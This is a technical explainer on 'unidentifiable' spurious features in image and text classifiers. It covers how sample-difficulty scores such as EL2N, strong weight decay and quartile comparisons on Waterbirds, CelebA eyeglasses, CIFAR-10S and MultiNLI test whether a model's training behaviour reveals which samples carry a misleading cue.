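# Unidentifiable spurious features: when a model's training behaviour does not reveal which samples carry a misleading cue

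## What are spurious features, and how is the difficulty of a training sample measured?

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a part of an input that often appears with a certain label in the training data but does not make that label correct. For example, an image classifier learns from labelled pictures to label new ones. If nearly all of its training pictures of camels show sand, it can do well by responding to the sand, and it will then make mistakes on camels in a meadow. Some spurious features are unidentifiable, meaning that the model's behaviour during training does not show which samples contain them. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) introduced the term in this sense in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They check whether a feature is unidentifiable using a score for how badly a model fits each training sample.

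Common examples of spurious features in images are backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, according to *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026). The survey is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. The core feature is the part of the input that makes the label correct, such as the bird in a picture labelled by type of bird. Mulchandani and Kim assume that every sample contains the core feature of its class, so a model that relied on it alone could in principle label everything correctly. Only a fraction of the samples in the class contain the spurious feature.

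They use the term spurious correlation only for the link that a network learns between the spurious feature and the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, instead apply the term to the pattern in the dataset itself. The narrower sense is useful because a dataset can contain such a pattern without every model learning it.

Models pick up these links because of what training rewards. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model f to make the average loss over all N training samples as small as possible:

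average loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. No term in the formula depends on why a prediction is right, so the model can learn to rely on sand if doing so lowers the average penalty.

### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

The usual test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built this dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, about 95% of each class appears on its matching background and the rest on the other.

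A group consists of all samples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that labelled each picture only by its background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule would be right half the time and wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its average test accuracy would still be reported as 95%, because researchers conventionally weight the groups by their shares of the training set.

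That is why they also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The gap can be this wide because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so a model could fail on all of them and its average would drop by only about a point. Worst-group accuracy also varies a good deal with the training settings, so small differences between papers mean little. In the same study, a much stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it to 21.3%, while Mulchandani and Kim report 74.8% for standard training on the same dataset.

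Worst-group accuracy works less well when there are many classes. Mulchandani and Kim use Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in fifteen classes where pictures of dog sleds and skis share snow, trees and hills. Low accuracy on dog sleds could come from the snow or from having too few dog sleds to learn from. So they count spurious misclassifications, which are test samples of one class that carry another class's spurious feature and that the model assigns to that other class. In this example, only dog sleds that the model labels as skis count. The rate of these errors still needs a baseline, since two classes may resemble each other in ways unrelated to the cue.

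The usual counterpart in language is MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the second sentence. LaBonte and colleagues found such words in 16% of the contradictions and in 2 to 3% of the other pairs.

### Simplicity bias and signal strength

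A network trained on Waterbirds could learn the bird, the background or both. Which it learns first depends heavily on simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple features before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone separates most of the pictures and fails only on polar bears. Shape also works for polar bears but needs a more complicated rule. They measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows.

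One of their experiments took this to an extreme. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to get every label right. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced one half at a time with a random draw from the dataset. The network's ability to tell the classes apart fell to chance when the digits were replaced, but did not change when the photographs were. It had learned only the digit, and neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed images fixed this.

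That result does not hold for all networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images and a method based on the leading spectral components of a network to find networks that do respond to the photograph. The amount of training data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, but only once the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity of the model. Results on a partly synthetic benchmark supported this prediction.

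How easily a model learns a particular feature is that feature's signal strength. Mulchandani and Kim name three things that determine it:

- Coverage, the share of training samples that carry the feature.
- The area it occupies and its position, since a large feature in the centre of an image is easier to learn than a small one at the edge.
- Noise, meaning how much the feature varies from one sample to the next.

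The Waterbirds background is strong on the first two counts, with 95% coverage within each class and most of the picture's area. Mulchandani and Kim describe the share of MultiNLI contradictions that contain a negation word as large, though it is about one in six. However, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and the words hardly vary because there are only four of them. Coverage on its own can thus understate how useful a cue is to a model.

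A spurious feature's strength relative to the core feature also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits with one spurious pixel whose brightness the experimenters could set. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and the simplicity bias of ordinary gradient descent helped. As the pixel grew brighter, the same bias began to hurt, and Muon, a newer training procedure that learns features at a more even pace, performed better.

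### Scoring the difficulty of a sample

Sample difficulty is a score for how badly a model fits one training sample. The version that matters most for what follows comes from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, who wanted to know which images they could delete from a training set without losing accuracy. They call it EL2N, short for error L2-norm. The recipe is to train a network for a few epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data), show it the sample, and write down the probabilities it assigns to the classes as a vector p. The label becomes a vector y with a 1 for the right class and 0 everywhere else, which is called a one-hot vector. The score is the length of the difference:

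difficulty = ‖p − y‖

If there are two classes and the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, then p = (0.9, 0.1), y = (1, 0), and the difference p − y is (−0.1, 0.1). Its length is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. If the right class gets 0.2, the difference is (−0.8, 0.8) and its length is about 1.13. The two-class score is √2 times the probability given to the wrong class, so it ranges from 0 to about 1.41.

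With more classes, the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. If there are ten classes and the right one gets 0.2, the score is again 1.13 when the other 0.8 all goes to a single wrong class, but only 0.84 when it is spread evenly over all nine. A cue that points firmly to one wrong label therefore raises the score more than general uncertainty does.

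The score has to be taken early in training because large networks eventually fit nearly all their training samples. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, their Waterbirds network was right on only 7% of the training images in its worst group. When they trained it fully with default settings, it was right on all of them, which leaves little error to rank samples by. The exact epoch is a choice, and Mulchandani and Kim use the first for Waterbirds, the fifth for MultiNLI and the tenth for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

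A sample's score also depends on chance, because two runs of the same network on the same data start from different random parameters and see the samples in a different order. Paul and colleagues define EL2N as an expectation over this randomness, estimate it from ten runs, and note that scores from a single network work less well. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) estimate that for scores taken at epoch 10, only 55% of the variance between samples on CIFAR-10 would reappear in a new run, and 58% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The rest is noise from the run. By the standard averaging formula they quote, ten runs would raise the CIFAR-10 figure to about 92%, which suggests that Paul and colleagues chose a suitable number.

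Researchers do not quite agree on whether difficulty belongs to the data or to the model. Paul and colleagues think the ranking is a property of the dataset, since scores from one network architecture worked well for pruning data for another. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, argue that a sample's difficulty cannot be defined independently of the model, the training algorithm and the rest of the training data. They trained one network forty times on CIFAR-10, then compared it with wider, deeper and differently designed ones, and many samples changed in difficulty by more than chance would explain. Still, about 85% of the variation among the different difficulty scores they tried lay along one common direction. The two positions are reasonably compatible if the broad ordering is stable but the place of an individual sample is not. When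 Kwok and colleagues split the data into an easy and a hard half and then repeated the exercise, 5 to 20% of the samples changed halves, even with scores averaged over five runs. A sample's difficulty score therefore always depends on the model and on when in training it is measured.

A sample can also get a high difficulty score for several reasons. Among their highest-scoring images, Paul and colleagues found atypical members of a class, odd camera angles, unusual backgrounds and wrong labels. Waterbirds also has some wrong labels. A waterbird in a bamboo forest may score 1.13 because the bird is hard to make out or because the forest pushes the prediction towards "landbird", and the score alone can't distinguish the two. A cue can also lower the score, so a barely visible duck can score low because it is on a lake.

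Fazla and Hashemi (2026) showed this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* by computing scores for Waterbirds images with and without their backgrounds. The scores changed markedly, and Fazla and Hashemi point out that an ordinary bird can score higher than an unusual one purely because of its background. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. On each of five datasets, EL2N identified the samples whose cue conflicts with their label clearly better than chance.

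In one experiment, Mulchandani and Kim separate the difficulty of the core feature from the effect of the spurious one by scoring every CIFAR-10 image before drawing a spurious line through some of them. They judge that the plain images contain no significant spurious cues, so the error early in training can measure the difficulty of the core feature alone. An ordinary photograph already includes its background when it is scored, so its score reflects both the core feature and the background.

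## What does it mean for a spurious feature to be unidentifiable?

In Waterbirds, the background affects the difficulty scores enough that the scores help identify birds on the wrong background. Mulchandani and Kim looked for settings where a model still learns a spurious feature but its training behaviour does not help in this way. Their main example uses CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour, gender and eyeglasses.

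The model is trained to tell men from women. Some of the men in the training set wear eyeglasses and none of the women do, so eyeglasses are a spurious feature of the male class. The test measures how often the model correctly labels women who wear eyeglasses, a group it never saw in training. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the training set includes a few birds of each class on the wrong background.

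There are two versions of this dataset. In one, 10% of the men wear glasses, and in the other 50% do. The only full composition that Mulchandani and Kim give, in their appendix, is for the 50% version:

| | Without eyeglasses | With eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,000 | 0 |
| Men | 2,500 | 2,500 |

They say that only a small minority of the men wear glasses, which is true of the 10% version but not this one. Coverage in both versions is well below the 95 to 97% that they consider typical of earlier work. Even so, adding a few men with glasses to the training set makes the model much worse on women with glasses.

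### The test with strong weight decay

Mulchandani and Kim tested whether training behaviour reveals who wears glasses by using the first step of a method from *Just Train Twice* by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021). This step relies on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training. A model with a strong penalty and little training time can fit only the easiest patterns. If the easiest pattern is a spurious feature, the model will classify most samples with that feature correctly and misclassify many without it. Its training errors then serve as a rough list of the samples that lack the cue. Liu and colleagues train a second model with extra weight on the listed samples.

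One of their datasets was the usual CelebA benchmark, a different task from the one with eyeglasses. The label is whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since about 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. For this task they set the weight decay to 0.1, a thousand times the value they used for standard training, and stopped training the first model after one epoch.

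Mulchandani and Kim applied strong weight decay to both tasks and compared the training accuracy of samples with and without the spurious feature. The two accuracies separated early in training in the hair task, but they did not separate in the eyeglasses task, even when half of the men wore glasses. A list of the model's errors would therefore have been little help in finding the men without glasses.

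In the hair task, the first model's errors only roughly separate the people who carry the cue from those who don't. Liu and colleagues report that the model misclassified 94.7% of the blond men, who lack the cue. Their figures also imply that it misclassified about half of the blond women, who have it. Because there are far more blond women than blond men, blond women made up about three quarters of the error list and blond men only 9.4%. They think this probably happened because only 15% of the people in the training set are blond, so the model had trouble with blond hair in general.

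Even so, the list was useful. Accuracy on blond men rose from 47.2% with standard training to at least 81.1%, the second model's worst-group accuracy. The list doesn't have to contain exactly the right samples. When Liu and colleagues replaced every Waterbirds image on it with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So a setting is identifiable if training behaviour gives useful information about which samples have the cue, even with some mistakes.

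One reason to be careful with the negative result for eyeglasses is that the test depends on its settings. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but that model's errors became less informative outside that range. A failure with some settings therefore doesn't show that the method would fail with all of them.

The two CelebA tasks also differ in much more than coverage, so comparing them can't show that low coverage is what makes the glasses hard to trace. The hair task has 162,770 training photographs and the eyeglasses task has 10,000. The hair classes are unequal in size, and gender affects the whole face while glasses cover a small part of it. The hair data also includes 1,387 blond men, whose gender points to the wrong label, and the eyeglasses data has no comparable group. Mulchandani and Kim's experiment with artificial lines in CIFAR-10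 images is a better-controlled test, because they change the strength of the cue and keep the task the same.

### What cannot be identified, and from what

A spurious feature is unidentifiable when we cannot tell which samples carry it from the model's behaviour on those samples during training. The feature can still be easy to detect in other ways. Anyone looking at the photographs would see the glasses at once, and a program trained to detect eyeglasses would find them too. Mulchandani and Kim needed CelebA's eyeglasses labels to build the dataset.

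They do not write this as a formula, but it is easy to do so. Let a be 1 if a sample has the spurious feature and 0 if it does not, let y be its class, and let s be some measure of the model's behaviour on it, such as its difficulty score. The feature is unidentifiable by that measure if, within a class,

P(s | a = 1, y) ≈ P(s | a = 0, y)

In words, samples with and without the feature get about the same range of scores, in about the same proportions. By Bayes' rule, it follows that

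P(a = 1 | s, y) ≈ P(a = 1 | y)

so knowing a sample's score hardly changes the probability that it has the feature. In the 10% version, about one in ten of the men with the highest scores would wear glasses, and so would about one in ten of those with the lowest. Choosing men by score would be no better than choosing them at random. Mulchandani and Kim check for this by sorting the samples by difficulty and comparing how those with and without the feature are spread.

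Whether a feature is unidentifiable depends on the measure s, because a feature that leaves the difficulty scores unchanged may still affect some other aspect of training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) likewise frames the problem as finding "some proxy signal in the training dynamics" when the groups are unlabelled. It proposes a new signal for the end of training, when the loss is close to zero on nearly all samples and no longer distinguishes them. The samples are then unidentifiable by their loss but identifiable by the new signal, even though the dataset and model are the same.

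Not knowing which samples carry a cue is different from not knowing what the cue is. Someone could know that the model relies on eyeglasses and still have no record of who wears them. Conversely, the error list from a Waterbirds model contains many birds on the wrong background, and a programmer could use it without noticing that backgrounds were the problem. NC State's press release *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* (2025) conflates the two problems when it describes the finding as showing that people cannot always identify the spurious features that cause problems.

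The two kinds of ignorance often go together in practice. If the programmer suspected eyeglasses, they could label the photographs by hand or with a detector, and the model's training behaviour would no longer matter much. So unidentifiability is mainly a problem for people who don't know what to look for. Kim says in the press release that the pair's remedy, removing a small part of the training data, is also meant for this situation.

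### A weak signal can be perfectly reliable

Mulchandani and Kim describe the spurious signal in their eyeglasses data as relatively weak. They mean that its coverage is low, since many of the men don't wear glasses. But glasses, when present, predict the label perfectly in the training set, because everyone who wears them is a man.

A rule that labels people with glasses as men and everyone else as women would be right on 75% of the photographs in the 50% version. In the 10% version, it would be right on 55% if the classes are again equal in size. It would mislabel only men without glasses. The hair task is nearly the opposite. Its spurious feature, being a woman, covers 94% of blond people but is poor evidence for the label, since only about 24% of women are blond.

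A common way to measure the strength of such a pattern misses this difference. Dharmasiri and colleagues use the ratio

bias ratio = P(feature | class) / P(feature)

which shows how much more common the feature is in one class than in the whole dataset. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, likewise define a spurious correlation by comparing these two probabilities, while holding the core feature fixed.

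The ratio for eyeglasses follows from Mulchandani and Kim's numbers, though they do not calculate it. In the 50% version, half of the men and a quarter of all people wear glasses, so the ratio is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. In the 10% version with equal classes, it is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. Only men wear glasses and men are half of the dataset, so glasses are twice as common among men as overall, whatever share of men wear them. With two classes of equal size, no feature can have a ratio above 2.

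Waterbirds has almost the same ratio as the eyeglasses data once its classes are equal in size. Water then appears behind 95% of waterbirds and half of all birds, a ratio of 1.9. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured 1.87 on a small random subset with roughly balanced classes. The ratio therefore does not distinguish Waterbirds, where training behaviour reveals which samples carry the cue, from the eyeglasses data, where it does not.

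Mutual information might seem a better choice because it does depend on coverage. Yang and colleagues use a normalised form of it to measure how strongly a feature is associated with a label. One simple version is the share of uncertainty about the label that knowing the feature removes.

In the 50% version, a random person's gender has 1 bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss. The quarter of people with glasses are all men, so no uncertainty remains for them. Among the other three quarters, one person in three is a man, which leaves 0.92 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so knowing whether someone wears glasses removes 31% of the uncertainty. In the 10% version, it removes only 5%.

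The table below compares the eyeglasses data with three datasets where training behaviour helps reveal which samples carry the misleading cue. The bias ratios in the last three rows come from Dharmasiri and colleagues, who left the classes at their original sizes. The uncertainty figures are new calculations from the group sizes.

| Spurious feature and label | Coverage | Share of samples with the feature that have the label | Bias ratio | Uncertainty removed | Identifiable? |
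|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses and male, 10% version | 10% | 100% | 2.00 | 5% | No |
| Eyeglasses and male, 50% version | 50% | 100% | 2.00 | 31% | No |
| Female and blond | 94% | 24% | 1.62 | 14% | Yes |
| Water and waterbird | 95% | 85% | 3.67 | 69% | Yes |
| Negation word and contradiction | 16% | 76% | 2.28 | 3% | Yes |

Mutual information is no better than the bias ratio at separating the identifiable datasets from the unidentifiable ones. Negation words remove less uncertainty than eyeglasses do in either version, yet Mulchandani and Kim class MultiNLI as identifiable. Coverage doesn't separate the datasets either, since negation words are identifiable at 16% coverage and glasses are unidentifiable at 50%. Only the third column divides the datasets correctly, and it does so in the opposite direction from what "weak" suggests, because the unidentifiable cue is the most reliable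 one.

Five rows from such different tasks are too few to support a general rule, but they show that how often a feature and a label occur together is not enough to predict whether training behaviour will reveal the feature. The other parts of signal strength and the difficulty of the core feature must matter too. Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another is much harder than spotting the word "never", which may be why negation words stand out despite their low coverage.

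### How weak, and how impossible?

Mulchandani and Kim are inconsistent about how weak the spurious signal has to be. In some places they describe it as weaker than the core feature's signal, and in others as only marginally stronger, or not exceptionally stronger. These descriptions are compatible if "weaker" means weaker than in earlier benchmarks. On that reading, a spurious feature becomes unidentifiable when its signal is not much stronger than the core feature's.

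That claim is hard to test on photographs because they provide no common scale for measuring the two signals. Nobody can say whether glasses are a slightly stronger or weaker signal than the rest of a man's face. But a researcher can measure whether the model behaves differently on men with and without glasses. It is therefore better to define an unidentifiable setting by the lack of such a difference, and to treat signal strength as a possible explanation for it.

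They also say sometimes that finding the samples with the spurious feature is difficult, and sometimes that it is impossible. Their experiments support "difficult", because strong weight decay and difficulty scores fail to separate these samples from the rest in certain datasets. To show that it is impossible, they would have to rule out every other measure of training behaviour and every other way of training the model.

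### The statistical meaning of the word

Statisticians already use "unidentifiable" in a stronger sense, for a quantity that even unlimited data could not determine. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this sense to spurious correlations in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* They consider data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and try to find the part of the input whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. This would expose spurious features if their relationship to the label changes from one environment to the next.

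In one of their models, the spurious part of the input is

spurious part = μ × label + noise

where μ can differ between environments. If μ is the same everywhere, the spurious part is as stable as the core feature. Zhou and colleagues prove that the core part is then unidentifiable, however many samples there are.

In the problem that Zhou and colleagues describe, we don't know which feature is the core one, and all of the data counts as evidence. In the eyeglasses example, we don't know which photographs contain the cue, and the only evidence is one model's training behaviour. More data or a different measure might solve the eyeglasses problem, but more samples from the same environments would not help with the other.

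A dataset can be identifiable in one sense but not the other. Suppose researchers collected Waterbirds images in five countries, and in every country 95% of each class appeared on its matching background. A model would still struggle early in training with the birds on the wrong background, so its behaviour would help to identify them. But comparing the countries would give no reason to think the bird, rather than the background, was the core feature. The reverse could be true of eyeglasses. A second set of photographs in which most of the people wearing glasses were women would show that the link between glasses and men was unstable, even if a model's behaviour on the first set did not reveal which men wore them.

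## How is unidentifiability checked with difficulty distributions?

The difficulty comparison that Mulchandani and Kim use to check whether a spurious feature is identifiable has four steps:

1. Train a network on the training set for a few epochs.
2. Compute the difficulty score ‖p − y‖ of every training sample.
3. Sort the samples from easiest to hardest and divide the list into four equal parts, or quartiles.
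4. Work out what percentage of the samples with the feature are in each quartile, and do the same for the samples without it.

If the feature doesn't affect the scores, each quartile will contain about 25% of the samples with the feature and about 25% of those without it. If the feature makes samples easier to fit, the samples with it will be concentrated in the easy quartiles.

### A line drawn on CIFAR-10 images

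The best-controlled use of the check is on CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial cue. Mulchandani and Kim pick one of the ten classes and draw a vertical line down the middle of some of its 5,000 training images, by setting a column of pixels in the first colour channel to its maximum of 255. No other class has the line during training. For the test, they draw the line on every image of another class and count how many the network assigns to the class that had it in training. If trucks had the line in training, for example, they might count how many cats with a line the network labels as trucks.

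The researchers can strengthen the cue by widening the line or by drawing it on more images, and they change only one of these in any experiment. For the difficulty comparison, they choose at random which images get the line. Images with easy and hard core features are then equally likely to get it, so apart from chance, any difference in difficulty between images with and without the line comes from the line itself.

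When the line was a much stronger signal than the core feature, nearly all the images containing it fell in the easier half of the list, and the network made spurious misclassifications on 58.0% of the test images. When the line was only slightly stronger than the core feature, the images containing it were spread evenly across the difficulty quartiles, but the network still made spurious misclassifications on 13.76% of the test images.

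Mulchandani and Kim don't report how often the network confuses the same two classes when it has never seen the line, so it is unclear how much of the 13.76% is due to the cue, though it is probably most of it. In a related experiment, the network made almost no such errors when only the 100 easiest images of the class had the line, which suggests that it rarely confuses the classes for other reasons. A bigger limitation is that they compare only two line strengths, so the results don't show how strong the line has to be before the images with it start to separate from the rest, or whether the change is sudden.

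### Results on photographs and sentences

Mulchandani and Kim also made the comparison on three of their other datasets:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Epoch of scoring | Where the carriers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S, strong version | Line | 10 | Nearly all in the easier half |
| CIFAR-10S, weak version | Line | 10 | Evenly across the quartiles |
| Waterbirds | Matching background | 1 | A large majority of the easier half are carriers |
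| MultiNLI | Negation word | 5 | Almost half in the easiest quartile, 15% in the hardest |
| CelebA | Eyeglasses | 10 | Evenly across the quartiles |

In Hard ImageNet, where each picture can contain several cues, pictures with and without the cues occur at every level of difficulty.

The description of Waterbirds would be true of almost any half of that dataset, because 95% of all its images are carriers. Half of the training set is only about 2,400 images, so it can hold at most 53% of the 4,555 carriers. They can't be concentrated in the easier half as they are in CIFAR-10S. The evidence therefore has to come from the 240 birds on the wrong background.

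The two groups together fill each quartile, so if c is the share of all sorted samples that have the feature,

c × (share of carriers in the quartile) + (1 − c) × (share of non-carriers in the quartile) = 0.25

Suppose 22% of the Waterbirds carriers were in the hardest quartile, close to the 25% expected from an even spread. With c = 0.95, 82% of the birds on the wrong background would then be in that quartile. When coverage is very high, the carriers can be spread almost evenly even though the other samples are heavily concentrated in one quartile, so a researcher should check both groups.

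### An earlier comparison using prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) had already compared difficulty with and without a cue in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, using a different score, prediction depth. At each layer of a network, they predict a sample's label from the labels of the 29 training samples that the network represents most similarly to it. The sample's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction stays the same. The prediction settles in the early layers for easy samples and near the end for hard ones.

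One of Murali and colleagues' tasks was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, so a network can recognise treated patients by the tube without learning what a collapsed lung looks like. They made two datasets with the same healthy patients. In one, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and in the other none did. In a network with 121 layers, the average prediction depth was 53.43 for the dataset with drains and 75.33 for the one without.

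The effect was even clearer with images of handwritten Japanese characters. Murali and colleagues added a white patch whose position depended on the character, and the average depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. A network trained on the patched images got about 8% of the ordinary test images right, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches.

These experiments compare datasets in which either all of the relevant samples have the cue or none do. They are good evidence that a strong cue makes samples easier, but they don't test a cue with low coverage. The X-ray comparison is also less controlled than the patch comparison, because patients with a drain may differ from the others in other ways, such as how far the lung had collapsed.

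Murali and colleagues concluded that harmful spurious features are those that are easier to learn than the core feature, and that monitoring difficulty early in training can reveal them. The weak line in CIFAR-10S counts against the second claim, because it changed the network's predictions without visibly affecting the spread of difficulty scores. However, Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty by prediction error, and prediction depth might have separated the images with the line from those without it.

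### What the quartiles reveal about a single sample

The quartile shares can be turned into the chance that a particular sample has the feature. By Bayes' rule,

chance that a sample in the quartile has the feature = base rate × (share of carriers in the quartile / 0.25)

The base rate is the proportion of carriers in the whole sorted list. In MultiNLI, about 16% of contradictions contain a negation word. If the list contains only contradictions, a sample from the easiest quartile has about a 32% chance of being a carrier, nearly double the base rate, because almost half of the carriers are in that quartile. In the hardest quartile, which contains 15% of the carriers, the chance is 16% × 0.15 / 0.25, or just under 10%.

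Even in this identifiable setting, about two thirds of the contradictions in the easiest quartile have no negation word. The difficulty scores are informative, but they don't reliably show which samples carry the cue. If the cue is spread evenly across difficulty, a sample's chance of carrying it equals the base rate in every quartile.

However, quartiles can hide a pattern among the few easiest samples. Suppose the 50 easiest of the 5,000 men in the eyeglasses data all wore glasses, and the rest were in random order. The easiest quartile would contain 26% of the men with glasses instead of 25%, a difference that is hard to see on a bar chart. Yet a researcher could pick out 50 men with glasses without error by taking the first 50 in the list.

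Average precision is a finer measure because it uses the whole order. The researcher goes down the list from the top, records at each carrier what fraction of the samples so far are carriers, and then averages those fractions. If a list of five samples has carriers in first and fourth place, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. For a long list in random order, average precision is close to the base rate.

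Dharmasiri and colleagues used average precision to test how well different scores find samples whose cue conflicts with their label. One of these, the forgetting score, counts how often a network learns a sample and later gets it wrong. On Waterbirds, ranking samples by this score gave an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. On MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, it gave 35.9%, compared with 30.4% for a random order. The MetaShift result is higher but improves much less on a random order, so average precision has to be compared with its baseline.

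### How many samples are enough?

Mulchandani and Kim show the spreads as bar charts and report no statistical test of evenness. Whether an even-looking chart is convincing depends on the number of carriers.

Suppose a dataset of several thousand samples has 100 carriers, and that 32, 27, 22 and 19 of them fall in the four quartiles, from easiest to hardest. If the feature made no difference, we would expect about 25 in each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from 25 and divides by 25:

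χ² = (7² + 2² + 3² + 6²) / 25 = 3.92

If the spread were even, chance would produce a value above 7.81 only about 5% of the time. The value here is 3.92, so these counts don't rule out an even spread. But if a larger dataset had 2,500 carriers in the same proportions, the statistic would be 98, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. With these proportions, the statistic reaches 7.81 at about 200 carriers.

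An even-looking histogram from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of an even distribution. With 100 samples that carry the cue, an observed share of 25% in one quartile is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 34%. The version of the eyeglasses data in which half of the men wear glasses has 2,500 such samples, which narrows the range to about 23% to 27%. Hard ImageNet has only 100 training pictures of skis in Mulchandani and Kim's set-up, so a claim that its cues are unidentifiable needs more caution.

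Very large datasets have the opposite problem. MultiNLI has roughly 11,000 contradictions with a negation word. If 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of them fell in the four quartiles, the statistic would be 8.8, above the threshold, but nobody could use such a small difference to find the carriers. Reporting the shares with their margins of error is more useful than reporting only whether the spread passed a test.

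### How an even spread can hide a difference

Some classes are harder to learn than others, and this can distort the comparison if the sorted list mixes them. Here is an invented example with the same group sizes as the eyeglasses data:

| | Easiest quartile | Second | Third | Hardest quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 625 | 625 | 625 | 625 |
| Men without glasses | 375 | 500 | 750 | 875 |
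| Women | 1,500 | 1,375 | 1,125 | 1,000 |

The difficulty scores help to find men with glasses, since 62.5% of the men in the easiest quartile wear glasses, compared with 42% of the men in the hardest. A researcher who compared men with glasses to everyone without glasses would miss this, because both groups are spread evenly across the quartiles. Each quartile contains 1,875 people without glasses when men and women are counted together.

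The solution is to make a separate list for each class. Mulchandani and Kim do this when they delete hard samples, removing the same proportion from every class because some classes are harder than others. They do not say whether they also made their quartiles class by class. The problem is known from research on data pruning, where Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing methods can produce classifiers that are highly biased between classes. Dharmasiri and colleagues likewise chose equal numbers from each class where they could, so that class imbalance would not be mistaken for an effect of the spurious feature.

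Even within a class, comparing difficulty can fail to reveal a cue's effect. Samples with the cue may be harder for some other reason, which can cancel out how much easier the cue makes them. Suppose glare on the lenses hides part of the face, so that men with glasses would average a difficulty score of 0.60 if glasses did not help predict the label, while other men average 0.50. If the network learns to use the glasses and this lowers the score by 0.10, both groups average 0.50.

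The glasses would still be unidentifiable by these scores if the whole distribution of difficulty matched as well as the average. But that wouldn't show that the glasses have no effect on difficulty. Mulchandani and Kim draw roughly this conclusion for unidentifiable settings, and it is reasonable for CIFAR-10S because they placed the lines at random. Nobody assigned the glasses in CelebA at random, so matching distributions there would show only the combined effect of the glasses and any other differences between images with and without them.

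Scoring the same sample with and without the cue is a better way to measure the cue's own effect, as Fazla and Hashemi did with the Waterbirds backgrounds. This is easy with CIFAR-10S, where the plain image already exists, and with text, where an experimenter can add or delete a word. Removing glasses from a photograph is harder, because the edit may leave traces that the network can learn.

### When to score, and how often

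Mulchandani and Kim scored the datasets at different epochs, which makes the results harder to compare. They scored the Waterbirds samples after one epoch, or about 38 updates (4,795 images in batches of 128), and the eyeglasses samples after ten epochs, or about 1,570 updates (10,000 images in batches of 64). Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the tenth epoch, the eyeglasses network may have fitted most of the faces whether or not it used glasses as a cue, and an earlier difference could have faded.

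There are two reasons to doubt that timing explains the whole contrast. First, in the test with strong weight decay, the eyeglasses data showed no separation after the first or second epoch either, although that test compared only accuracy, which is coarser than the difficulty score. Second, both versions of CIFAR-10S were scored at the same epoch. A stronger test would plot the quartile shares at every epoch.

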